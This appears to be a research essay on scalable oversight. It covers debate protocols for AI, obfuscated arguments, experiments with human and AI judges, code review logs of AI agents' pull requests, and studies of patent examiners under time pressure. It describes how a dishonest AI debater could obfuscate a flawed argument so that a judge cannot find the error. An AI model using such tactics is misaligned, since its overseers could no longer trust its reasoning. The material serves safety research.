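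Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Tests can show that such a number has factors without finding them. The honest debater says the number has prime factors, and offers a primality test with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it has none, and argues that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably say which, they could factor the number.

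The game has the same structure as the prime-counting example from 2018, except that the honest debater can't tell which half is wrong. If the debate keeps splitting the range, it nearly always ends at a range that contains no factor, so the dishonest debater appears to be right. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. An honest debater might convince the judge that the primality proof is much easier to check than the factoring claim, so that failing to find a mistake in the proof is some evidence that it is correct. They considered the physics arguments harder to dismiss this way, and report that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. This shows that people of ordinary ability can use the strategy. The post gives no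 success rates, so it doesn't show how often the strategy would fool a judge. It also doesn't show how often a trained AI would use it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on debate only for arguments in which a random search would find a flaw. Such an argument is either small enough to search or robust enough to fail only if many of its steps are wrong. In the complexity analogy, limiting debaters to polynomial time shrinks the set of trustworthy conclusions from PSPACE to MA, the class in which an efficient checker with access to random numbers reads a single written proof. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that small or that robust. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out, in reasonable time, a case that a layperson could check step by step.

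### One flaw in ten thousand steps

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, its conclusion depends on every one of them, and exactly one is wrong. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 9,500 to have a 95% chance. At a minute per step, that takes 158 hours, or about four working weeks. If the opponent can point to the flaw, the judge only has to check that step, which takes one minute.

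Each step takes one minute to judge, so a log of the time per step would show no variance. The time needed to find the flaw does vary, and the side that wrote the argument influences it. Suppose one argument in a hundred is like this and the opponent can settle each of the others in a minute. The mean is then 96 minutes per argument, and the one hard case takes 99% of the judge's time.

Robust arguments take far less work to check. The table shows how many random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong step.

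| Wrong steps among 10,000 | Checks needed | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 158 hours |
| 10 | about 2,600 | 43 hours |
| 100 | about 290 | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 29 | 29 minutes |

A judge who checks about 290 steps and finds them all correct has good evidence for a conclusion that would still hold with up to 99 wrong steps, but very little evidence for one that a single wrong step would overturn.

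Sound arguments can take just as much work to check as flawed ones. A dishonest opponent facing a correct 10,000-step argument can claim that there is probably an error somewhere, and the judge can't refute this without checking nearly every step. As with the time limits discussed earlier, the judge rewards obfuscation by accepting an unfinished argument and penalises honest debaters by rejecting it.

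The judge's mistakes add to the difficulty. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions an AI over a limited number of rounds. The person rejects the AI's claim at the first failed check, or if the rounds run out before enough checks have passed. Each further check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also gives a true one another chance to be wrongly rejected. If the person wrongly fails one sound step in a thousand, a correct argument has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 checks, but about a one in 13,000 chance of surviving 9,500.

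A real person may do worse. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Splitting an argument into small steps therefore doesn't guarantee that each step is easy to judge. The simulations by Zhang and colleagues used AI models in place of the human checker, so they don't show how reliable people would be.

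An AI debater could read 10,000 steps quickly, so an argument of that length is a problem only if no AI can search it reliably. Barnes and Christiano similarly argue that, with enough computing power to check all the steps, both debaters could write out their proofs and have a model trained to imitate human judgement look for flaws. Obfuscation becomes a serious problem when the argument is too large for the debaters to search, or when they can't predict what a person would say about each step.

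### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by limiting arguments to what the honest debater can search. If an AI needs T steps to complete a task when it doesn't have to convince anyone, the honest debater needs a number of steps roughly proportional to T log T. The number of human judgements does not depend on T. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

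In the paper's example, an AI drafts a long legal contract, and a human rater sees only a small, fixed number of its sentences. This requires the AI to write out its reasoning in a form that people could judge correct given enough time, which excludes answers it reaches through something like an expert's intuition and can't spell out. For software, the AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Both debaters must also be able to predict human judgements accurately.

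Prover–estimator debate, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation*, doesn't require the full written argument. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into sub-claims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability of each. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. That sub-claim becomes the subject of the next round, and in the last round a human decides whether the remaining claim is true.

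The estimator can judge the conclusion false without finding the flaw. If one of 10,000 steps contains a hidden error, the estimator can give each step a 99.99% chance of being right. A prover that doesn't know where the error is can't reliably pick a step on which that estimate is wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving write in a 2025 summary of the protocol that a dishonest prover's guesses about the estimator's mistakes are then no better than a coin flip, and its expected reward is close to zero.

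But an estimator can give the same numbers when all 10,000 steps are correct. The honest prover can't win by objecting that 99.99% should have been 100%, because the difference is too small. The protocol can't distinguish these two cases, so it rejects both. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs a stable argument, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims can't change its conclusion.

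In symbols, let f be the rule that combines the answers to the sub-claims into a conclusion, and let B be a randomly chosen set of sub-claims whose answers, if all of them were reversed, would reverse the conclusion. The argument is stable with parameter ρ (rho) if, however B is chosen,

max over i of P(sub-claim i is in B) ≥ 1/ρ.

So overturning the conclusion requires changing the probability of at least one sub-claim by at least 1/ρ, and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. This form of the condition comes from a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which a 2026 paper discussed below shows is equivalent to stability.

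If a conclusion needs all n of its sub-claims to be true, B can be a single sub-claim chosen at random. Then no probability has to change by more than 1/n, so ρ = n. For the argument with 10,000 steps, ρ is 10,000. If the conclusion needs only a majority of them to be true and two thirds of the sub-claims support it, at least a quarter of the supporting ones would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, so ρ is about 4.

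An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem, according to a footnote in the version dated July 2026. Three of the authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found the error and fixed it by using marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each sub-claim taken alone. The two can differ greatly. If exactly one of 10,000 steps is wrong and all are equally suspect, each step taken alone is 99.99% likely to be right, but the last one is certain to be wrong if the first 9,999 are right.

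The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds even when arguments are unstable, but only on average over a distribution of questions, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of questions after training. If 1% of questions are hard, a protocol that is right 99% of the time could be wrong on every hard one.

### Whether this settles the problem

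In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarise the protocol and say that it offers one route to stability but doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. They proved that a stable argument exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. That leaves the theoretical question of whether a condition weaker than independence would be enough, and the practical one of when people can find independent evidence and recognise it as independent.

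Barnes replied under the post that the technical work was impressive but shouldn't substantially change anyone's view on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it. The 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem.

In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau asked why the update should be small, given that the new protocol protects against dishonest arguments. Barnes answered that anyone could get that protection by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments of a certain kind from dishonest ones, and she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. She also pointed out that stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate,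 such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

These comments addressed the earlier definition of stability, but her point about proofs also applies to the corrected one, since an argument that needs all n of its steps still has ρ = n. (Formal proofs that a computer can check are an exception in practice, because a machine can afford to check every step.)

Irving agreed with Barnes and said his side hoped to run more experiments with human participants and build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments. He also said the theory assumes two debaters with the same knowledge and heuristics, for example when both are copies of one model. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to use arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

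Barnes did see reasons for hope. Her recipe might not work for arbitrary claims, and the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. A protocol might also be able to identify cases where the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Mathematicians can often make this judgement about a proposed lemma, and a protocol that could do so would let a judge trust some long and fragile arguments.

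On the evidence so far, Barnes has the stronger argument. The protocol removes the reward for obfuscation, which helps if a trained AI would otherwise learn to obfuscate. But it does so by refusing cases that are hard to check, and we can't tell from the theorem how many sound answers it refuses as a result.

### Pricing an argument before checking it

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which Brown-Cohen co-wrote, gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater breaks its claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. The second calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If this sensitivity, ρ, exceeds an agreed limit, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise, the second picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. After d rounds,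 a human judges the remaining sub-claim.

In their example, an AI doing social science research defends a modelling assumption by saying that most published papers in the field support it. If it says that two thirds of them do when the majority don't, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support must be misreported, so checking one of those at random catches the lie at least a quarter of the time. If the AI says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one misreported paper could reverse the conclusion, and the opponent would have to check all 50. The new protocol lets the opponent win by pointing out that fragility.

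If the first debater's answer is wrong, each run catches it with probability at least ρ^(−d), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, the full argument has 970,299 end points. If ρ is 4, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer, so about 190 runs, each needing one human judgement, are enough to catch it with 95% probability.

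The protocol improves on prover–estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for every individual question, so errors can't be concentrated in a small fraction of difficult questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which the authors expect to make training more stable.

It also makes the number of judgements needed to find a flaw predictable. The second debater can work out ρ from the structure of the argument before anyone has judged a sub-claim, so the protocol in effect rejects arguments that exceed the limit before judging begins. This weakens the second link of the variance claim, that verification effort is hard to predict, at least for the effort of locating a flaw. But as in the rewinding protocol, every judgement counts the same however long it takes.

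Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can consult but not look inside. For the argument that needs all 10,000 steps, their bound means that a checker who is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is a flaw, must make at least 9,000 judgements. The count includes judgements that an honest debater simulates on the checker's behalf. Doubly-efficient debate can shift nearly all of that work to an AI, but it can't eliminate the work.

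All these protocols assume that at least one debater is honest, or would become so in training. Guan and colleagues drop that assumption in the rewinding protocol described earlier, which questions a single AI. It needs a sample of about 1/ε judgements, where ε is the fraction of judgements that can be wrong without overturning the correct answer. The trade-off is the same as in the table above, and the protocol fails on the same arguments.

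### Tests with judges

Earlier experiments gave mixed results, as Carro and colleagues recount in a 2026 paper discussed below. Short debates about a long text didn't help judges who hadn't read it all. Later studies found that debate beat consultancy, the usual baseline in which a single AI argues for one answer, when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters passing on information, with little improvement in the judge's ability to check an argument.

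Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate as a way to produce the right-or-wrong labels used to train an AI. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. The researchers scored the labels by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

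| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

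The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that improved, the rate at which judges approved bad solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Approving a bad solution is the more serious error in training because it rewards flawed reasoning. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals changed few verdicts, so one independent critique was about as useful as a full debate and took less compute.

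In the two failures, the judge seems to have skipped checking the solution itself. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether the judge had worked through the solution before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. In both failed pairs, the critic was also no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so deferring to it brought no benefit. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

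In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges on claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people across five experiments, chosen so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In the main debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

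Human judges got 41.3% of two-way choices right before the debate and 57.6% after it. The improvement was statistically significant, but they still got more than two in five wrong. Consultancy didn't help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several judges' verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among AI judges with no belief planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the AI judges started with high accuracy, probably because the facts were in their training data, so this is a weak test of whether debate can teach a judge something new.

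The human judges' confidence gave some indication of which verdicts to trust. In the pooled data from individual debates and group deliberation, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold, so an overseer who used it to decide which cases needed more work would have to re-examine nearly three quarters of them.

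Neither paper's main text reports how long judges took or how much their times varied. Elasky and colleagues looked at whether AI judges verified a solution but not at how much work it took. Carro and colleagues fixed the length of their debates, so a judge read at most 600 words of argument and no case could become much longer than the rest. Even if they had recorded judging times, a long tail would have been hard to see in that design.

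Neither study set out to produce obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues say the concern doesn't directly apply to their format, and Carro and colleagues describe their task as structurally simple, with no long chains of reasoning. The results are evidence about whether a judge benefits from hearing an opposing case, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the opponent knows a flaw exists and can't find it.

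In the 2025 discussion, Irving said that experiments since the original work on obfuscation had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes wanted studies with well-trained judges who engage deeply and reach the right answer very reliably. She argued that aiming for a statistically significant advantage over a baseline requires many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

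## Review logs: how uneven and how predictable checking effort is

Neither of the recent debate experiments reported how long its judges took over each case. Software projects keep dated records of how people checked millions of pull requests, which offer a better chance of seeing whether a few checks take far more effort than the rest. In these records, waiting time and the amount of discussion differ enormously between pull requests, but neither measures how many minutes a reviewer spent.

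### What a pull request records

A developer or an AI agent opens a pull request by submitting edited files with a description of the change. Automated tests usually run first. A reviewer then reads the edits and approves them, comments on particular lines or asks for changes. The author may respond with further commits (saved sets of edits). Finally, somebody merges the pull request or closes it without merging. The hosting site stores the time of each event, the comments and the successive versions of the code.

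*Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) divided each review's history at three points: the first response from someone other than the author, the acceptance, and the merge. Across about 570,000 reviews from open-source projects, it found delays before the first response and between acceptance and merging. On Phabricator, one of the two review systems studied, shortening the second delay could speed up reviews by 29% to 63%. Because the time to merge includes this waiting, reviewers may have spent only ten minutes on a change that took two weeks to merge.

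Comments are a closer measure of attention, but a reviewer can read code closely and write nothing. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) reports that reviewers on GitHub often leave no comment when they find the code satisfactory. *First Come First Served* (2022) covers 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, and only 12% of those pull requests received a review comment from a person. We can't tell from a log how many of the other 88% anyone read.

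### How uneven the waits are

vLLM and SGLang are two open-source programs for running large language models, and both projects now merge hundreds of changes a month. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, measured the time from opening to merging for every merged pull request they could collect. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the median was 1.04 days in vLLM and 0.62 days in SGLang. The slowest tenth took at least 16.8 and 14.3 days.

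The 90th-percentile wait was 16 times the median in one project and 23 times in the other. If waits followed an exponential distribution, it would be only 3.3 times the median.

An older and broader sample looks much the same. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found that half of the pull requests merged within 18 hours, three quarters within 82 hours and 90% within 318 hours. All three figures fit a lognormal distribution with σ of about 2.2, compared with 1.8 in the earlier invented example of checking times. In that distribution, the slowest tenth of pull requests would account for about 83% of the total waiting time. That share is uncertain, because distributions that match all three figures can still differ greatly beyond the 90th percentile.

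Agents' pull requests fall into two groups. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,707 pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub, and found that 28.3% merged in under a minute. Others went through rounds of feedback, and some of these were eventually rejected after the agent failed to respond. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) used nearly the same data and found that 57.7% of merged changes merged within six minutes. Among merged changes that drew a review or a comment, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours.

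Nearly all of the pull requests merged within a minute came from OpenAI's Codex. About 43% of its pull requests were merged that fast, compared with 3% for Claude, 1% for Devin and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. Codex opens pull requests through the account of the developer who launched it, and that developer may have read the code beforehand. The median instant merge changed 68 lines, which is a lot to read carefully in less than a minute, so either somebody had already checked the code or nobody did, and the log doesn't show which.

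### Whether the tail is heavy in the strict sense

Formal fits to code review times are hard to find. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) plots the number of reviews and comments on recent changes in 1,398 projects and describes both as "seemingly" following a power law. That judgement rests on how the plots look, but *Are human interactivity times lognormal?* (2016) shows that grouping lognormal data into bins can make it resemble a power law. The difference matters for queues because a power law, unlike a lognormal, can have infinite variance.

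The nearest thing to a proper fit concerns repairing bugs. Wu, Shi and Ma (2017), in *Revealing Task Driven Knowledge Worker Behaviors in Open Source Software Communities*, examined more than 41,000 bug fixes in Eclipse, a widely used programming tool. Developers finished about half of them within 100 hours, but the mean was 1,238 hours. The times followed a stretched exponential, in which the chance of a job lasting longer than t falls as

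e^(−(t/τ)^β),

where τ (tau) sets the time scale and β (beta) the thickness of the tail. Any β below 1 gives a tail that is heavy in the strict sense, but with finite variance. Here β is roughly a third. At exactly a third, the squared coefficient of variation C² is 19, not far below the 25 that produced a mean wait of 26 hours in the earlier queueing example.

Bug-fixing times are also elapsed times, and they include a lot of work besides checking. Manuscript review is more like checking. In *Editorial process in scientific journals* (2011), a lognormal and a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted the waiting times at the journals studied almost equally well. Only the lognormal is strictly heavy-tailed, because the cutoff eventually makes the power law's tail fall exponentially. So even good data may not settle whether the times are strictly heavy-tailed.

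Whether the tail is cut off hardly matters for planning a reviewer's week, since a tail that ends at several months can still ruin the schedule. The more serious gap in the evidence for the first link is that all these studies measure elapsed time or count comments, not the hours a reviewer works on a change. Those hours could be much less uneven than the days the change waits.

### Predicting which changes will be costly

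The second link is that verification costs are hard to predict before checking starts. Dao and colleagues tested something close to this. They added up the reviews and comments on each pull request and labelled the top fifth "high cost". They trained a model to identify this fifth using information available when the agent opened the pull request, such as the number of lines added, the types of file touched and the length of the description.

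They scored the model by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high-effort change above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The model scored 0.96 when trained on earlier changes and tested on later ones. Most of that came from size, since the number of changed lines alone scored 0.93. On repositories absent from the training data, the model's score fell to 0.83 and the score for size alone fell to 0.65.

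Russo's analysis suggests why. Even after Russo controlled for the change, the agent and the repository's popularity, language and activity, differences between repositories accounted for about two fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve and about three fifths of the variation in the number of comments. Some projects discuss changes much more than others before merging them, and a model tested on projects from its training data can pick up those habits indirectly. A team with a long record of its own reviews might get closer to the higher figure, while a team starting from other people's data should expect the lower one.

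This also changes what the model is predicting. If the same change would draw ten comments in one project and none in another, the comment count depends on the reviewers as well as on how hard the change was to check.

Dao and colleagues also report that a team with time to review only the 20% of changes that the model ranked highest would catch 69% of the high-effort ones. If 200 out of 1,000 changes were high-effort, the team would find 138 of them by reviewing the top 200, while a random selection of 200 would include about 40. The other 62 would be among the 800 changes that the model ranked lower, so about one in thirteen of those would be high-effort.

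The researchers found that the changes the model missed included small ones that looked safe but stalled because the agent couldn't handle subjective feedback. Small changes are hard to screen because so few of them are high-effort to review. Among changes under 51 lines, the model's AUC was again 0.96, but only 3.5% of the fifth it ranked highest were high-effort. A reviewer would have had to look at about 340 small changes to find a dozen high-effort ones, and would have found about three by ranking on size alone.

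In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of predicting the amount of effort. Using only information available at submission, their models explained 20% of the variation (R²) in the number of comments and 12% in time to merge, with an average error of 24 hours. They attribute the weak results to factors outside the change, including reviewers' availability, queues and each project's way of working.

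An AUC of 0.83 and an R² of 0.12 can be compatible because they measure different outcomes and reward different abilities. AUC depends only on putting changes in the right order. R² depends on squared errors, so when a few waits are extremely long, a model that underestimates them gets a low score however well it orders the rest. A model can therefore be good at identifying suspicious changes but poor at predicting whether one of them will take an hour or ten.

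These results only partly support the second link in the argument. The models rank changes well enough to help a team decide which ones to send to its best reviewers, which counts against the claim that nobody can identify hard cases beforehand. They are much less useful for deciding how many hours to book, although some of what they failed to predict was time spent waiting in the queue, which isn't a property of the work being checked.

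A forecast of effort also doesn't indicate whether the work is good. When Pansuriya and colleagues predicted whether a change would be merged, their best AUC was 0.68. Because 92% of the changes were merged, always guessing "merged" scored almost as well as their models on another common measure.

### Effort spent and effort needed

All of these results are based on logs of the effort reviewers spent, but the variance claim is about the effort a proper check would need. The two are equal only if reviewers finish every check, so more data of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem.

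Suppose 95 changes need ten minutes of checking each and five need ten hours each. Checking everything would take about 66 hours, 76% of it on the five hard cases. If a hurried reviewer checks the 95 properly but approves each hard case after a five-minute skim, the log will show about 16 hours of work. Less than 3% of that time will be on the hard cases, so they will appear to be the quickest to check.

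A model trained on this log would predict that changes like those five take little effort to check, and would send future ones to the fast track. It would also score very well on its own tests, because the test data would contain the same mistake. The AUC of 0.96 shows that reviewers' behaviour in those projects was predictable, but it would be just as high if they had consistently skipped whatever was hardest.

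Statisticians call a measurement censored when it stops before the thing being measured has finished. They usually know which measurements stopped early and can allow for it. This was the case in Russo's data, where the records of agents' pull requests ended on 30 July 2025 but those of human ones ran until June 2026. Applying the earlier date to both made 8% of the resolved human pull requests count as unresolved. Dropping those 8% cut the variance of resolution times within repositories by about a quarter, even on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme values.

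When a reviewer gives up and clicks "approve", the check looks complete in the log. No statistical correction can recover the extra time a full check would have taken without outside information about which approvals were genuine.

Reviewers' effort seems to run out partway through a review. *First Come First Served* found that files shown later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after allowing for lines changed and whether the file was a test. In *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), larger pull requests had comments on a smaller share of their files. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so a file's position has little to do with how much checking it needs, and the drop in comments on later files is more likely due to fading attention.

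A difficult item can also leave a short record when someone quickly passes it to another person. Wu and colleagues found that as Eclipse developers received more bugs, they fixed a smaller share and reassigned more. Above about 21 bugs in three months, which the researchers classed as overload, developers also reassigned bugs faster, sometimes within an hour. The time they took to fix the bugs they kept hardly changed, so fixing times alone would not have revealed the overload.

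The wait times for vLLM and SGLang also leave out changes that were never merged. Over the same period, the monthly ratio of changes merged to changes opened fell from 0.69 to 0.54 in vLLM and from 0.70 to 0.62 in SGLang. Some of the unmerged changes were surely bad or redundant, but others may be hard cases that reviewers kept putting off. Putting off a case this way counts as skipping it, but doesn't add to the tail of merge times.

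The logs overstate the effort of some easy checks because they count idle time, and understate the effort of some hard ones because reviewers skip work. We don't know the size of either error, so we can't say whether the true distribution of effort has a heavier or lighter tail than the recorded one.

### How often agents' changes go unreviewed

The damage from censoring depends on how much work gets through with little or no checking. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

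That may already be out of date. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers the full histories of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes by agents had received no human review. By February 2026 that share was about 12%, slightly below the rate for changes by people, which held steady at about 14%. Over the same months, the median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

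The timing of the data casts doubt on the prediction studies. The models learned to identify low-effort reviews from AIDev's agent records, which run from December 2024 to July 2025. Many changes in that period may count as low-effort only because nobody looked at them.

How often teams skipped review also depended on the type of change. In the data from Agarwal and colleagues, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. The researchers infer that projects judge which changes are risky and review those. If they are right, much of the skipping is sensible triage of work that people consider safe, rather than the avoidance of hard cases described in the third link.

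It is less clear who does the reviewing. On average, the pull request's author was the only one to examine 40% of a project's agent changes, compared with 22% of its human changes. For agent changes, that author is often the person who launched the agent. Their review counts as independent if the agent is regarded as the author, which makes independent review look more common for agents' work than for people's, but it counts as self-approval if the agent is regarded as a tool. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible and say that such records may not reflect the depth of a review or the difficulty of the change.

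Comments on particular lines give some idea of how thoroughly reviewers check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. For changes with no detected AI use, the share that received a formal human review stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026, but human comments per 1,000 lines in the reviewed changes fell to 46% of their early-2024 level. For changes made with AI, they fell to 36% of that level.

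Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output nearly tripled, rising by 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments across that much more code, the comment rate would have dropped to about 35% of its earlier level. The match is rough, since it compares a median with a pooled rate, but it is what we would expect if human attention had stayed fixed while the amount of code grew. The drop could also reflect better code, or automated reviewers catching the obvious problems first.

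Review was thinnest for what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. By the end of the period, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, down from about 50% in early 2024. Only 3% to 7% of the changes had any comment on a specific line, compared with 20% to 26% for everyone else.

vLLM and SGLang seem to point the other way. Li and colleagues found that comments per merged change there rose about fourfold while the size of the typical change barely moved. However, they counted comments in the general discussion and left out those attached to lines of code, and they estimate that bots produced 15% to 20% of the increase. More people may be talking about each change without anyone reading the code more closely. It is also possible that two well-staffed projects have kept up where others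 haven't.

### Faults that appear after merging

Later repairs indirectly show what reviewers missed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged agent changes for 30 days and found that 4.5% needed a later pull request to fix a problem they had introduced. The odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high as for human changes in the same repositories.

Across all the repositories, agent changes that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and had fewer reviews and comments, as we would expect if thin review let errors through. This small effect did not appear in a comparison within repositories that also controlled for the number of files. In that comparison, review time made no significant difference, while a change with ten times as many reviews and comments had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the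 odds.

Within a project, the changes that had taken the most work before merging were also the most likely to need more work afterwards, even though people had reviewed them more closely. This gives the fourth link some support, because it suggests that items that take more effort to check contain more errors. It isn't evidence about hard cases that reviewers skipped, since a skipped change may have few commits and no comments. The count of fixes has the same weakness as the count of comments, because it includes only the faults that somebody noticed within a month and repaired.

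## Natural experiments: patent examiners, doctors and software firms under load

A review log shows how long a check took, but not what the reviewer would have done with more time. To find that out, we need to see the same person check similar items under different amounts of pressure. Employers rarely run such tests on purpose, but their rules or chance sometimes create them.

If the items in such a natural experiment stay alike and nothing else about the job changes, any change in people's decisions must come from the pressure. Real cases meet these conditions only partly. A US Patent Office rule that gives examiners fewer hours after a promotion meets them fairly well. The arrival of AI coding tools meets them less well, because the tools change the code that reviewers see as well as the amount of it.

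### Patent examiners with fewer hours

To decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, a patent examiner searches for "prior art", the earlier patents and publications that might describe the invention or something close to it. An examiner spends about 19 hours on an average application, including the search, the written decision and any argument with the applicant.

The Patent Office sets the expected hours per application by technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts them by 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. In compound tools, one of the simplest, the same grades get 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

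Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study the effect of review time. They followed about 9,000 examiners across more than 1.1 million applications and compared each examiner's work at different grades. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a small group of examiners in the same field, so a promotion shouldn't change the mix of applications an examiner receives. To check this, the researchers looked at the applicant's size and whether the applicant had already filed abroad, neither of which an examiner can influence. Neither changed much with promotion.

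The same examiner granted patents 18.6 percentage points more often at GS-14 than at GS-7, against an overall grant rate of 68%. Some of that difference could reflect experience. When Frakes and Wasserman controlled for years of service, it was 10.3 points.

The timing also suggests that review hours affect the grant rate. From GS-12 upwards, where examiners often stay at one grade for years, the grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually declined until the next one. Examiners in their ninth year or later at GS-14 had a grant rate more than 5 percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. If examiners became more lenient with age or higher pay, the rate should have kept rising between promotions, since pay also rises within a grade.

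Examiners with less time cut back most on the slowest part of the job. An examiner can reject an application for lack of novelty with one earlier document that covers the invention, but rejecting it as obvious usually requires piecing together several documents and explaining why a skilled person would have combined them. Obviousness made up 45% of rejections on average, and that share was 5 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Examiners also seem to have done less searching of their own. On the patents they granted, the share of prior art that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by about 5 points, or 2 points after allowing for experience.

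### Whether the extra patents were bad ones

More grants could mean that junior examiners had been too strict. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at US patents on inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which use similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices granted patents on 44% of these inventions. This share was 7 percentage points lower for US patents that examiners granted at GS-14 than for those they granted at GS-7.

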